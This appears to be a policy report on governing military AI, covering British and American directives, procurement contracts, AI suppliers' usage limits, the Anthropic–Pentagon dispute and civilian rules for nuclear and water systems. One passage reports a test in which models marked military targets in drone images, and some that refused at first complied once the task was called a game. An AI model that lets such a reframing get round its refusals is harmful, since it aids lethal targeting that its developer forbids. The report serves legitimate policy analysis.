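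The rating counts only the risk that remains if the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". This is normal in risk management, but it works poorly when the safeguard is a person. Suppose a team rates its targeting tool's risk as severe without safeguards, but moderate if an officer reviews every proposal. The army could then approve the tool without referring it to a higher authority, on the assumption that the officer will catch its errors. The experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt that assumption. A better procedure would test the reviewers with planted errors and base the rating on how many they catch.

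The ministry singles out AI in weapons and strikes for special attention. But a team has to refer such a project to the ministry's AI policy unit only when the level of risk warrants it, so referral depends on the same rating.

Outsiders can't see how teams arrive at the rating either. The toolkit for assessing ethical risk is in the directive's second part, which was not available to the public in mid-2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for project teams that work with the ministry.

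### The first year of responsible AI officers

Each part of the ministry must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement, backed by evidence an auditor could check. The MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025) summarises the first statements. It lists 17 organisations that had named an officer, including the army, navy and air force, the defence science laboratory and AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads.

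These officers make sure their organisation has the right processes, training and routes for raising concerns. They don't build, test or certify systems, or decide on their deployment. The army's officer for responsible AI therefore vouches only for the army's procedures, and someone else has to vouch for tools such as targeting systems.

The MOD described its progress as "at a formative stage". Several organisations had updated their internal policies, and over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. A minority said they were not yet using AI. A few had set up AI centres, and some had adapted the ministry's general assurance framework to their own work.

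The unfinished work matters more for a targeting tool. Every statement named the shortage of qualified people as the biggest problem. Teams still lacked guidance that turned the policy into steps for particular uses, and some organisations said they urgently needed more consistent contract terms. At a May 2024 meeting of its ethics panel, the MOD (2024) had already noted that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets would have to cover training, skills and technical assurance.

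The ministry also concludes that its governance matches the amount of AI in use. Readers can't check this, because the published summary doesn't give the number of systems assessed, refused or halted. The summary ends with a promise to carry out "the report's recommendations" but doesn't list them.

On the five levels of adoption, the United Kingdom has a published policy and the beginnings of internal procedures. The report is weak evidence of practice in operations, and a statement from one official to another in the same ministry is not an external check. The ethics panel, which had met ten times since 2021, includes academics and members of civil society, but it only advises.

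Some of the missing tools have since become available. The ministry's AI centre has published a handbook that shows suppliers what evidence it expects, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. In March 2026 it also opened the AI Model Arena, where the ministry can compare models against its own benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. That would give buyers evidence beyond suppliers' own claims. But in June 2026, *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) still described practical difficulties in carrying out the directive. The ministry had promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

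### American rules under a faster timetable

The best-known American rule, Directive 3000.09, covers far fewer systems than the British rules. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It deals with autonomy in weapons and requires realistic testing. Officials near the top of the department must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before forces field it. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including guns that defend ships and bases under an operator's supervision. Software that only proposes targets to an officer would probably not need the review either. The British rules do cover such software, but they may let a middle-ranking body approve it.

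Under the Pentagon's broader ethical principles of 2020, military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A 2022 plan for implementing them called for standard contract language on independent testing, monitoring, and what happens if forces can't use a product in line with the principles. In the SIPRI study *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) treat the directive, the principles and the plan as the country's general guidance on buying military AI.

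Schedules for fielding military AI have changed much more than the written policies. In August 2023 the Pentagon started the Replicator initiative to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, a process that normally takes years. Officials said the existing policies still applied. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, as the defence secretary is now called, ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force. A month later, Goussac and Boulanin still found no clear public account of how officials would fit legal, safety and ethical reviews into such a schedule.

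A government can weaken a rule without deleting it. If officials have three weeks for a review that used to take six months, they will check less, even if the directive reads the same. The fact that the three texts were still in force in early 2026 is therefore only modest evidence that officials apply them as before. The texts are also the department's own policies, so a secretary can rewrite them without asking Congress.

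### NATO's missing certificate and China's silence on procedure

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. It revised its AI strategy in 2024. A board of allied officials has been working on a certification standard for responsible AI to put the principles into practice. In November 2024, the MOD described the standard as still in development.

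A common certificate would be useful because allies share software and data, and without one each ally has to check the others' products itself. Under the British directive, the responsible officer must make sure foreign AI meets British policy before British forces use it. If thirty-two allies each did this separately, they would repeat a lot of work, and the smaller ones may not have the staff to do it. But a certificate would be only as reliable as the tests behind it, and a tool that passed in one country's exercises might still fail in another's terrain.

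China's published statements on military AI are mostly about goals. In 2017 Xi Jinping called for faster "military intelligentisation", which Goussac and Boulanin explain as the integration of AI and other new technologies into a joint force. In a 2021 position paper, China told other governments that weapons should remain under human control. Neither text specifies who in the Chinese armed forces approves a system or what tests it must pass first. None of the nine sets of principles compared in the SIPRI study is Chinese. China's forces may well have strict internal procedures, since commanders everywhere want reliable weapons, but outsiders can't give them credit for unpublished rules.

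### Why principles get lost between policy and purchase

A ministry can have good principles and still buy a tool that doesn't meet them, because different people write the policy and the contract. Goussac and Boulanin studied how this happens, using public documents, interviews with procurement officials and other experts, and a closed workshop. Their examples from Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States illustrate the problem but aren't a representative sample of countries.

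Military purchasing typically runs through six phases: working out what the forces need, turning that into technical requirements, looking for suppliers, choosing one, managing the contract, and reviewing the result. Ministries designed this sequence for hardware. The American F-35 fighter began as a concept in the mid-1990s, and the first aircraft arrived in 2011. AI companies told a British parliamentary committee that they measure product timelines in weeks or months.

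Principles can be lost at several points. If the ministry's requirements call for a "reliable" system without giving a number, the supplier and the testers have no target to work to. Adding traceability after the engineers have chosen a design is expensive. When a ministry works closely with a company to save time, the company may start to influence what the ministry decides it needs, so that nobody asks whether a simpler tool would do.

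British procurement rules show the gap between principles and procedures. In 2024 the MOD adopted a new procurement model, with limits of five years for equipment and three for digital programmes. Under this model, the ministry encourages teams to field a basic version early and improve it, but it doesn't specify how to apply its commitments on responsible AI. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* adds that there is still no separate route for buying software or AI. JSP 936 requires performance monitoring, but this duty has not yet become a concrete contract term.

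Defence ministries could do much more of this through contracts. The first two columns of the table below draw on the SIPRI study and the 2022 American plan. The third applies each contract term to a hypothetical targeting tool.

| Principle | Contract term | Effect on the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | A maximum error rate, which an independent tester measures | The army pays in full only after the tool passes on cases the supplier has never seen |
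| Traceability | Delivery of documentation and records | Investigators can find out what data lay behind a proposal |
| Lawfulness | Documents for the legal review, and a new assessment as the system changes | The supplier must announce an update that adds a new type of target before installing it |
| Governability | A remedy if forces can't use the system in line with policy | The supplier repairs the tool or takes it back |
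| Accountability | A division of responsibility for particular failures | The supplier answers for a faulty update, and the army for use in untested conditions |

The contract term on reliability is the hardest to write. The army has to know what error rate it can accept, and it needs its own testers or a trusted outside firm, because a supplier's assurance cannot replace a test. The MOD's shortage of qualified staff therefore weakens its contracts as well as its oversight.

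Ministries are also limited by their bargaining power. Afina reports that most of the states in UNIDIR's 2025 consultations expected to buy military AI from abroad, and that many wanted the developer to share knowledge during and after the sale. A small country that buys a few licences can ask for training data and logs, but a large company may refuse. Some suppliers also restrict how customers may use their models, which can lead to disputes.

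### Legal review of software that keeps changing

For parties to Additional Protocol I, the legal review is the only one of these procedures that a treaty expressly requires. As Goussac and Boulanin point out, Article 36 doesn't define "new", so lawyers can disagree about when a software update calls for another review.

Somebody has to decide which updates could change the legal assessment. An update that makes the targeting tool slightly better at recognising antennas probably doesn't, but one that lets it propose individual people, identified by their phones, might. If engineers decide alone, they may not notice the legal difference, and if lawyers have to read every update, they will fall behind. The British duty to seek legal advice at the start and again at relevant stages helps because it covers all AI projects, whether or not the product counts as a weapon, but it doesn't specify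 which stages are relevant.

Some ministries have gone further in how they organise this. Afina mentions a state whose armed forces have a unit dedicated to making sure military AI complies with humanitarian law. She doesn't name the state, so readers can't compare its work with the British approach.

### Counting the states that have a policy

There is no reliable count of how many states have a military AI policy, partly because "policy" can mean anything from a page of principles to a directive like JSP 936. The count also depends heavily on the method used, as two recent lists show.

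Goussac and Boulanin compare published principles for responsible military AI, including those of four national governments: France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They selected documents to compare and didn't try to cover every one. They left out Canada, for example, although they cite its 2024 defence AI strategy elsewhere in the study.

Afina names eight states whose national AI strategies came up in the 2025 consultations: Azerbaijan, Egypt, Ghana, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, the Philippines and Viet Nam. The list depends on who attended and what they mentioned, and some of the strategies are general and may apply only partly to the armed forces.

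The two lists have no country in common, and with Canada they total 13 states. The true number could be higher or lower, because this count omits every government that neither study had reason to mention and counts a general strategy that barely covers the armed forces the same as the British directive. Several governments reported that they were drafting a strategy. UNIDIR has written draft guidelines for such documents, and governments told it that a dedicated strategy would help them identify what they lack, set objectives and find funding.

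Legal reviews are even harder to count. More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I and so have a duty to conduct them, but there is no official register of those that do. SIPRI published a compendium of national practice in 2017, and an online portal now collects information on how states carry out reviews. A count based on either would cover only states with some public record of their procedure, and it would not show how often they had used that procedure or whether they had ever rejected a weapon.

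### The cost of slowing down

Armed forces often object that all this takes too long. The British army told the MOD that governance "should not be overly bureaucratic", and Ukraine's experience supports the complaint. Russia adapts so fast that new software can lose its advantage within months. If a drone's software would be useful for eight months before the enemy changes its jamming, a six-month approval leaves troops two months of use, while a one-month approval leaves them seven. In that situation, soldiers can die because a careful procedure delayed the software.

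Ukraine has responded by letting units buy directly from an online market with over 1,000 products. Products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review first, though few details are public. The government has said it doesn't plan to regulate AI in the defence sector, because it wants rapid innovation.

The usual reply is that an untested system fails the people who rely on it. CSIS warns that even a tool that passed its tests can fail six months later. The MOD claims that clear rules have helped teams move ahead with more confidence because they know what they have to show. That is the ministry's own assessment, but it is plausible for a company that would otherwise have to guess what its customer wants.

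Both sides have a point. A ministry can partly address the objection by shortening the wait between committees without changing the tests. It can also approve a product for one narrow use first and broaden the approval as results come in.

A ministry can safely postpone more testing when mistakes show up quickly in use. A drone crew usually sees when its drone misses a tank, and can tell the manufacturer the same evening. An officer who approves a strike on the wrong house may never find out, because the building is gone and nobody on her side can inspect the site. Combat use is therefore a poor substitute for testing targeting software, which should be among the last products to get a shortened approval.

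## Limits set by the companies that supply military AI

A supplier's terms can forbid a defence ministry from using software as it had planned, even if the ministry has tested it thoroughly. This problem is fairly new, since a company that makes artillery shells doesn't normally restrict how an army uses them. Companies that make general-purpose language models sell much the same technology to schools, banks and armed forces, usually with a list of forbidden uses. The list can include uses that no treaty covers, and the company can usually change it without asking any government.

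### What the Global Commission asks of companies

GC REAIM asks developers of general-purpose AI for safeguards to prevent anyone from repurposing their systems "for unlawful uses or in inappropriate contexts". It says they should also create ways to track military reuse, which governments could use to monitor where the systems end up. Developers should set rules for what they disclose to clients about military and dual-use systems and, where secrecy allows, measure error rates for different protected groups. Their staff should have a clear way to raise ethical concerns, including about whether a system is necessary at all.

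The Commission doesn't say who decides that a lawful use is "inappropriate", and a supplier and its customer may well disagree. Its tracking proposal is meant to help governments, so it would do little for a company that wants to know how a government is using its model. These proposals are voluntary, and the Commission notes that international law imposes no direct liability on companies. But it wants states to require suppliers by contract to show early on that they have reduced the risks.

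### From general bans to particular uses

The main developers have changed their written policies several times since 2024.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses, but kept one on developing or using weapons |
| November 2024 | Meta | Opened its Llama models to US national security agencies and their contractors, although the standard terms barred military use |
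| February 2025 | Google | Dropped its 2018 pledge not to develop weapons, or surveillance that violates international norms |
| By January 2026 | Anthropic | Allowed defence users offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Stated that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions" |
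| October 2026 | Anthropic | Barred the use of Claude, its language model, to build software for targeting or fire control, or to weaponise drones |

The first three changes removed or relaxed broad bans. The later entries limit particular uses, and they protect fewer people. Google's old pledge referred to international norms on surveillance, whereas the limits at OpenAI and Anthropic cover only domestic surveillance, so they don't protect foreigners such as Germans or Iranians.

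A ban on lethal autonomous warfare wouldn't stop the officer from using the targeting tool, since she approves each strike. OpenAI's ban on automated decisions, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), probably wouldn't either. Anthropic's October rules, described in NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, would forbid building the tool with Claude. It is unclear whether they apply to defence customers, who previously had looser terms than the public.

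### The ultimatum of February 2026

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and their relations with Anthropic were good at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what happened next, and the facts are mostly undisputed.

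In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and on surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

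Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on lethal autonomous warfare by saying that Claude was not yet reliable enough for it and that a mistake could be grave. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law was never written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei in person that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that the department had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department keep a company's products out of its contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to compel companies to supply what it needs.

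Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, over an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. On 3 March he made formal designations under two laws.

### How other suppliers responded

Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic's case in Washington, but the companies themselves did not join the case in the filings of March and April 2026, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Four technology trade associations, retired senior officers and 149 former judges also supported Anthropic.

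OpenAI said in July that its contract has limits that look very similar to the two for which the Pentagon punished Anthropic, although Hegseth's January order required all suppliers to allow "any lawful use". OpenAI's limits may fit that requirement because they forbid only what American law or Pentagon policy already forbids. Or the Pentagon may have objected less to Anthropic's limits than to Anthropic deciding what they meant. OpenAI's statement doesn't settle this, since much depends on the exact contract wording and on who interprets it.

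### Two courts and two results

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, D.C., because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum. By the time of the ruling, it had dropped the claim that Anthropic could get into Claude through a back door once the department was using it, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic, which officials based largely on the company's public criticism. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. She also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before he called it a threat.

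On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, but the Washington court applied a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers "any person". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that under this law the majority did not need to find a hostile motive. It was enough that Claude's training could limit what the model would do in an operation.

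According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms. The refusal is weak evidence about a defence system, because the agency appears to be the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health body, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic also worked with the government to fix the problem. The statement is more serious, although Amodei had said in February that his company had never objected to particular operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law also required malicious intent.

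The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that it wanted to make an example of a critic, while the Washington majority found that it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The majority's practical worry is real, since a model that refuses a task during an operation is dangerous whatever its maker intended. But any language model might do that, so this worry alone doesn't explain why the department singled out Anthropic.

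### Where the case stands

A permanent injunction blocks the broader designation, but the one under the Supply Chain Security Act remains in force. Even so, contractors have to remove Claude from defence work only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

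On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, which is broader than the two limits in dispute in February. He may have had the October rules in mind, but they can't have been the reason for the March designation.

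Anthropic says the exclusion has lost it billions of dollars in business, a figure no court has confirmed. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the most any company has raised in a share listing. A start-up that depended on defence contracts would find it much harder to refuse.

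### Who should decide on lawful uses

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a government, and courts and legislatures can restrain it, whereas Amodei was not elected. A company with a veto over lawful uses could also block something most citizens want, such as the defence of an ally. On the practical side, officers need to know that a tool will work when they turn to it, and if every supplier had its own list of restrictions, somebody would have to check which model may help with which mission.

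Anthropic's argument for its limit on autonomous weapons is mainly about reliability. Such a limit resembles the maximum load in an aircraft manual, which few people would call a veto over air force policy. The company that trained a model probably knows more than its customers about how the model fails. But this argument would no longer justify the limit if Claude proved reliable in realistic tests.

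The limit on surveillance has a different basis. Whether the law has fallen behind the technology is a political question, on which an AI company has no special authority. But a company doesn't need any to decline a sale, and people may refuse to take part in something legal that they think is wrong. Anthropic also told the court that dropping its limits would contradict its founding values.

The word "lawful" also limits military use less than the Pentagon suggests. There is no treaty on autonomous weapons, so the main limit is a directive that the secretary can rewrite. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" therefore accepts whatever the department's policy later allows, within the general law of war. This is a good reason to want firmer rules, ideally from Congress. OpenAI says companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the highest-risk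 military uses.

The two principles conflict less than the dispute suggests, as long as the department can buy elsewhere. Lin noted that nobody disputed the department's right to choose its supplier. If it had only ended Anthropic's contract, the government would still have decided how to fight and the company what to sell. This arrangement would fail only if every capable supplier refused, because the companies would then in effect be making policy.

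The designation goes further because it also covers other contractors' use of Claude. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that the government could now use the same law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with military needs. A developer that followed the Global Commission's advice and built in safeguards against lawful but "inappropriate" uses might count as a supply chain risk.

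### What a company can enforce on a classified network

Anthropic supplies national security agencies with separate models called Claude Gov. The California order shows how little control the company keeps over them.

| Means of control | Ordinary commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Affects what the model refuses | Affects what the model refuses |
| Automatic monitoring | Detects harmful use and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
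| Usage policy | A contract | A contract, with no direct view of how the Pentagon uses the model |

A supplier can enforce a contract only if it finds out about a breach. If officers used Claude Gov in a forbidden way, Anthropic would have to learn of it from a journalist or an insider, and much of the evidence would be secret. It could then sue or end the agreement, but it couldn't switch the model off. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the Washington majority thought Anthropic could in theory influence the model through updates. Withholding updates would give the company some leverage, but only after months.

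Training is the only one of the three that keeps working without the supplier, but it is imprecise. A model asked to mark the vehicles in a drone photograph usually can't distinguish a request from a game designer, an officer who will check the result, or a weapon that will fire on the marked vehicles. NDTV reports that the evaluation firm Vals AI asked leading models to mark military targets in such images and that most complied, with Anthropic's among the most compliant. Some models that refused at first complied once the researchers called the task a game, and no automatic filter blocked a response. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and promised more safeguards. The October rules forbid building targeting software, which isn't quite the same as marking a picture, but the test suggests that training alone won't enforce them.

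Models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama, are even harder to control because an army can run them on its own computers without telling the developer.

A better arrangement would need someone with a security clearance who works for neither the supplier nor the customer. Claude Gov already records risk scores, so a contract could let a congressional auditor read them and report breaches to both parties. The supplier would learn whether the customer was keeping to the contract, without gaining any way to interfere with an operation.

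## International guidance for civilian high-stakes uses

Many civilian industries have a regulator that is independent of both suppliers and customers. Nuclear regulators can stop a plant from using software they don't trust, and medical regulators can keep unproven diagnostic programs off the market. Armed forces have no such regulator for AI, and most of the general AI rules that governments have written since 2021 won't create one because they exclude defence.

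### How the general rules leave out defence

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed of these rules. It doesn't apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private contractor (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). The Act's recitals explain that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law is better suited to military AI (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 24*).

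The second reason is stronger for weapons than for other military AI. International humanitarian law limits whom an officer may attack, but the exclusion also covers software that ranks recruits or predicts which lorries will break down, and that law has no rules for such software.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted a convention on AI in 2024 that excludes national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international law. The Council of Europe (2026) calls the convention the first legally binding treaty of its kind, which is slightly premature because it needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU, which isn't a Council member,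 ratified it on 15 May 2026. By mid-June the convention had 21 signatories, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still listed no date for its entry into force for the EU.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to set up two bodies that are also "limited to the non-military domain" (*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report on AI's opportunities and risks. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and others.

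That limit became firmer during the negotiations. According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), it first appeared explicitly in the draft of 24 June. The UN General Assembly's June draft said only that the resolution itself focused on non-military AI, whereas the final text also restricts what the panel and the Dialogue may do. The panel therefore cannot assess whether targeting software works. It could still review studies of how doctors or pilots respond to wrong advice from a computer, and a defence ministry would learn a good deal from it.

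### When the police and the army share a system

Suppose a company makes a program that finds a particular vehicle in drone video. Recital 24 of the AI Act explains how the exclusion works for a product like this:

- If the company sells it only to the army, the Act doesn't apply.
- If the company sells it to the army and the police, the product must comply, but the army's use of it stays outside the Act.
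- If the army lends its own copy to the police for a robbery case, the Act applies to that use, and the police must make sure the program complies.
- If the army borrows the police copy for a military operation, the Act doesn't apply to the operation.

An army that buys a product also sold to the police benefits from the documentation and testing done for civilian use. But the tests will have covered ordinary streets, and the product may do much worse when an enemy hides vehicles under nets.

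It is hardest to tell whether the EU AI Act applies when the police claim to be protecting national security. The Act excludes national security but not public security, and a search for a suspected bomber could count as either. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that this distinction is difficult in practice and that EU case law may narrow the exclusion. If it does, a government couldn't escape the Act just by calling a police operation a matter of national security. Until a court decides such a case, the police and their suppliers can't be sure whether the Act applies.

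### How the EU's high-risk category works

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A supplier has to work through roughly these steps:

1. **Classification.** A system is high-risk if it is, or protects the safety of, a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a lift. It is also high-risk if its use is on a list that includes policing, border control, courts and the safety of water and power supplies. A listed system can escape if it only does a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. The supplier makes that judgement first and must document it.
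2. **Design and records.** The supplier manages risks, checks the data, writes technical documentation and makes the system keep logs. It also has to reach a suitable level of accuracy and security.
3. **Human oversight.** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The Act expressly mentions automation bias.
4. **Conformity assessment.** The supplier shows that the system meets the requirements, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, the EU's sign of compliance. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.
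5. **Use.** The customer assigns competent people to oversee the system, monitors it and keeps its logs. Suppliers must report serious incidents to the authorities.

The fourth step is limited because suppliers assess themselves for most uses on the list. An outside body does the assessment mainly for regulated products and for some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. The Act therefore relies heavily on later enforcement by authorities, who can demand documents and, if necessary, source code, and can take a system off the market. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so a police force may face no fine even where its supplier does.

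The Act's human oversight rules are in one respect stricter than anything states have agreed for military targeting. When a system identifies someone remotely by biometrics, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The separation matters because a second crew member helped little in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulations. However, EU or national law can waive the second check for police and border forces where it would be disproportionate.

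None of these duties applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in July 2026 (National Law Review, July 2026).

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on the list, such as policing, courts and power supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that need a safety check, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

*Cop out*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, criticises the EU AI Act's exemptions for police, border and justice authorities. It lists uses of AI that studies for EU institutions have considered, such as assigning asylum seekers to detention centres, though Statewatch knew of nobody using AI for these purposes. The postponement of the Act's high-risk rules gives authorities another 16 months in which they could start before the rules apply.

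### Nuclear power plants

In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which covers uses from maintenance planning to reactor protection. According to ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024), this was the first time regulators from different countries had written principles for AI in the nuclear industry.

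The regulators sort these uses by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. When a failure could be serious, they ask whether anyone can check the output in time. An engineer who uses AI to help design a safety system can check the design before anyone builds it. When an algorithm continuously adjusts a reactor, nobody can check each adjustment in time, so either the algorithm has to work or something else has to catch its mistakes. Whether the officer can check the targeting tool's output also depends on how much time there is.

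Some seemingly harmless uses of AI can make a nuclear plant less safe, even when the software has no direct contact with the reactor. The regulators give the example of an AI system that studies a turbine's maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often. Each shutdown can force the reactor to stop as well, and the reactor's safety systems have to act more often than they should.

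The regulators consider most AI systems too complex for testing alone to provide significant assurance of safety, and they know of no method for calculating how often an AI component will fail. They would rather rely on the design of the plant. They say operators should use the simplest technology that does the job, and a conventional system should block any dangerous output from the AI. If AI sets the speed of a pump, for instance, an ordinary limiter can reject a speed outside the safe range. The Global Commission's fixed operating limits follow the same idea, which suits a reactor well because engineers know what range is safe.

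The paper also warns of automation bias in the control room and of the opposite mistake, in which operators second-guess everything the AI does. Reactor operators are used to predictable instruments whose logic they can memorise, so training on those instruments prepares them poorly for a system nobody can fully explain.

Yet the regulators say their paper contains neither requirements nor guidance. Even if one of them accepts a use, the other two may refuse it.

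The newest broad text is *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes and safeguards civilian nuclear energy. It covers data, design, upkeep and relations with regulators, and advises plant owners to start by asking why they need AI at all. But the IAEA left the safety and security of AI to a separate publication, and the advice doesn't represent a consensus of its member states. A working group of 30 states and more than 130 experts is continuing the work. According to the IAEA's *Technical Meeting on Artificial Intelligence Use in Nuclear Operations*, a meeting planned for 30 November to 4 December 2026 was to cover topics including how to classify AI applications by their importance for safety.

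It is too early to say how well plants follow any of this, because most applications were still pilots when the IAEA wrote its report. But its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in NDTV's *Nuclear Plants Were Hacked, Working To Prevent It* that plants already have "a lot" of AI in design, safety and operations, though he may have been using the term more loosely than the report did. In August 2026 a company and several American industry groups announced that an assistant for searching plant documents was available across the fleet, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). This use is fairly low-risk, as long as workers check the assistant's answers about maintenance.

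Regulators are still practising how to assess riskier uses. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* describes an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project in which regulators and plant operators worked through a mock safety case for AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data. Some officials want to go much faster. At an IAEA symposium in December 2025, Rian Bahran of the US Department of Energy suggested that AI could reduce the human share of managing and running a plant to 5%, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *L'AIEA envisage d'accroître l'efficacité des centrales avec l'IA*. An operator who does 5% of the work would have trouble staying alert enough to take over when the AI fails.

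### Water, power and industrial control

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. The agencies included CISA, the American civilian cyber agency, and ASD's ACSC, its Australian counterpart. Although many civilian AI rules exclude defence, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, also helped write this advice for civilian waterworks.

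ADMIN Magazine's *CISA Releases Guidelines for AI Integration in Operational Technology* and other sources outline the guide's four principles. Operators should understand AI's risks, consider whether AI suits the particular use, set up governance and testing, and build in safety measures such as human oversight and a way to fail safely. The agencies strongly advise against letting language models make safety decisions in operational technology.

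The guidance lists model drift as a risk, meaning that a model can become less accurate as conditions change. In a hypothetical example, a waterworks trains a model during a dry summer to set its chlorine dose. In autumn, rain washes mud into the river and the water needs a different dose, but the model was not trained on such water. An operator who still measures chlorine by hand would notice the problem, but one who relies on the model's readings might not. An army has no comparable test to detect drift in a targeting tool.

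The guide is voluntary, and the owners and operators of critical infrastructure it is meant for don't have to report whether they follow it. In the EU, the AI Act will make some of the same precautions compulsory in December 2027 for AI that protects the safety of water, gas, heating or electricity supplies. Elsewhere, oversight depends largely on whether a country has a regulator for the industry. Electricity often has a strong one, but a small town's waterworks may have no regulator that would ask about its software.

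### Police and courts

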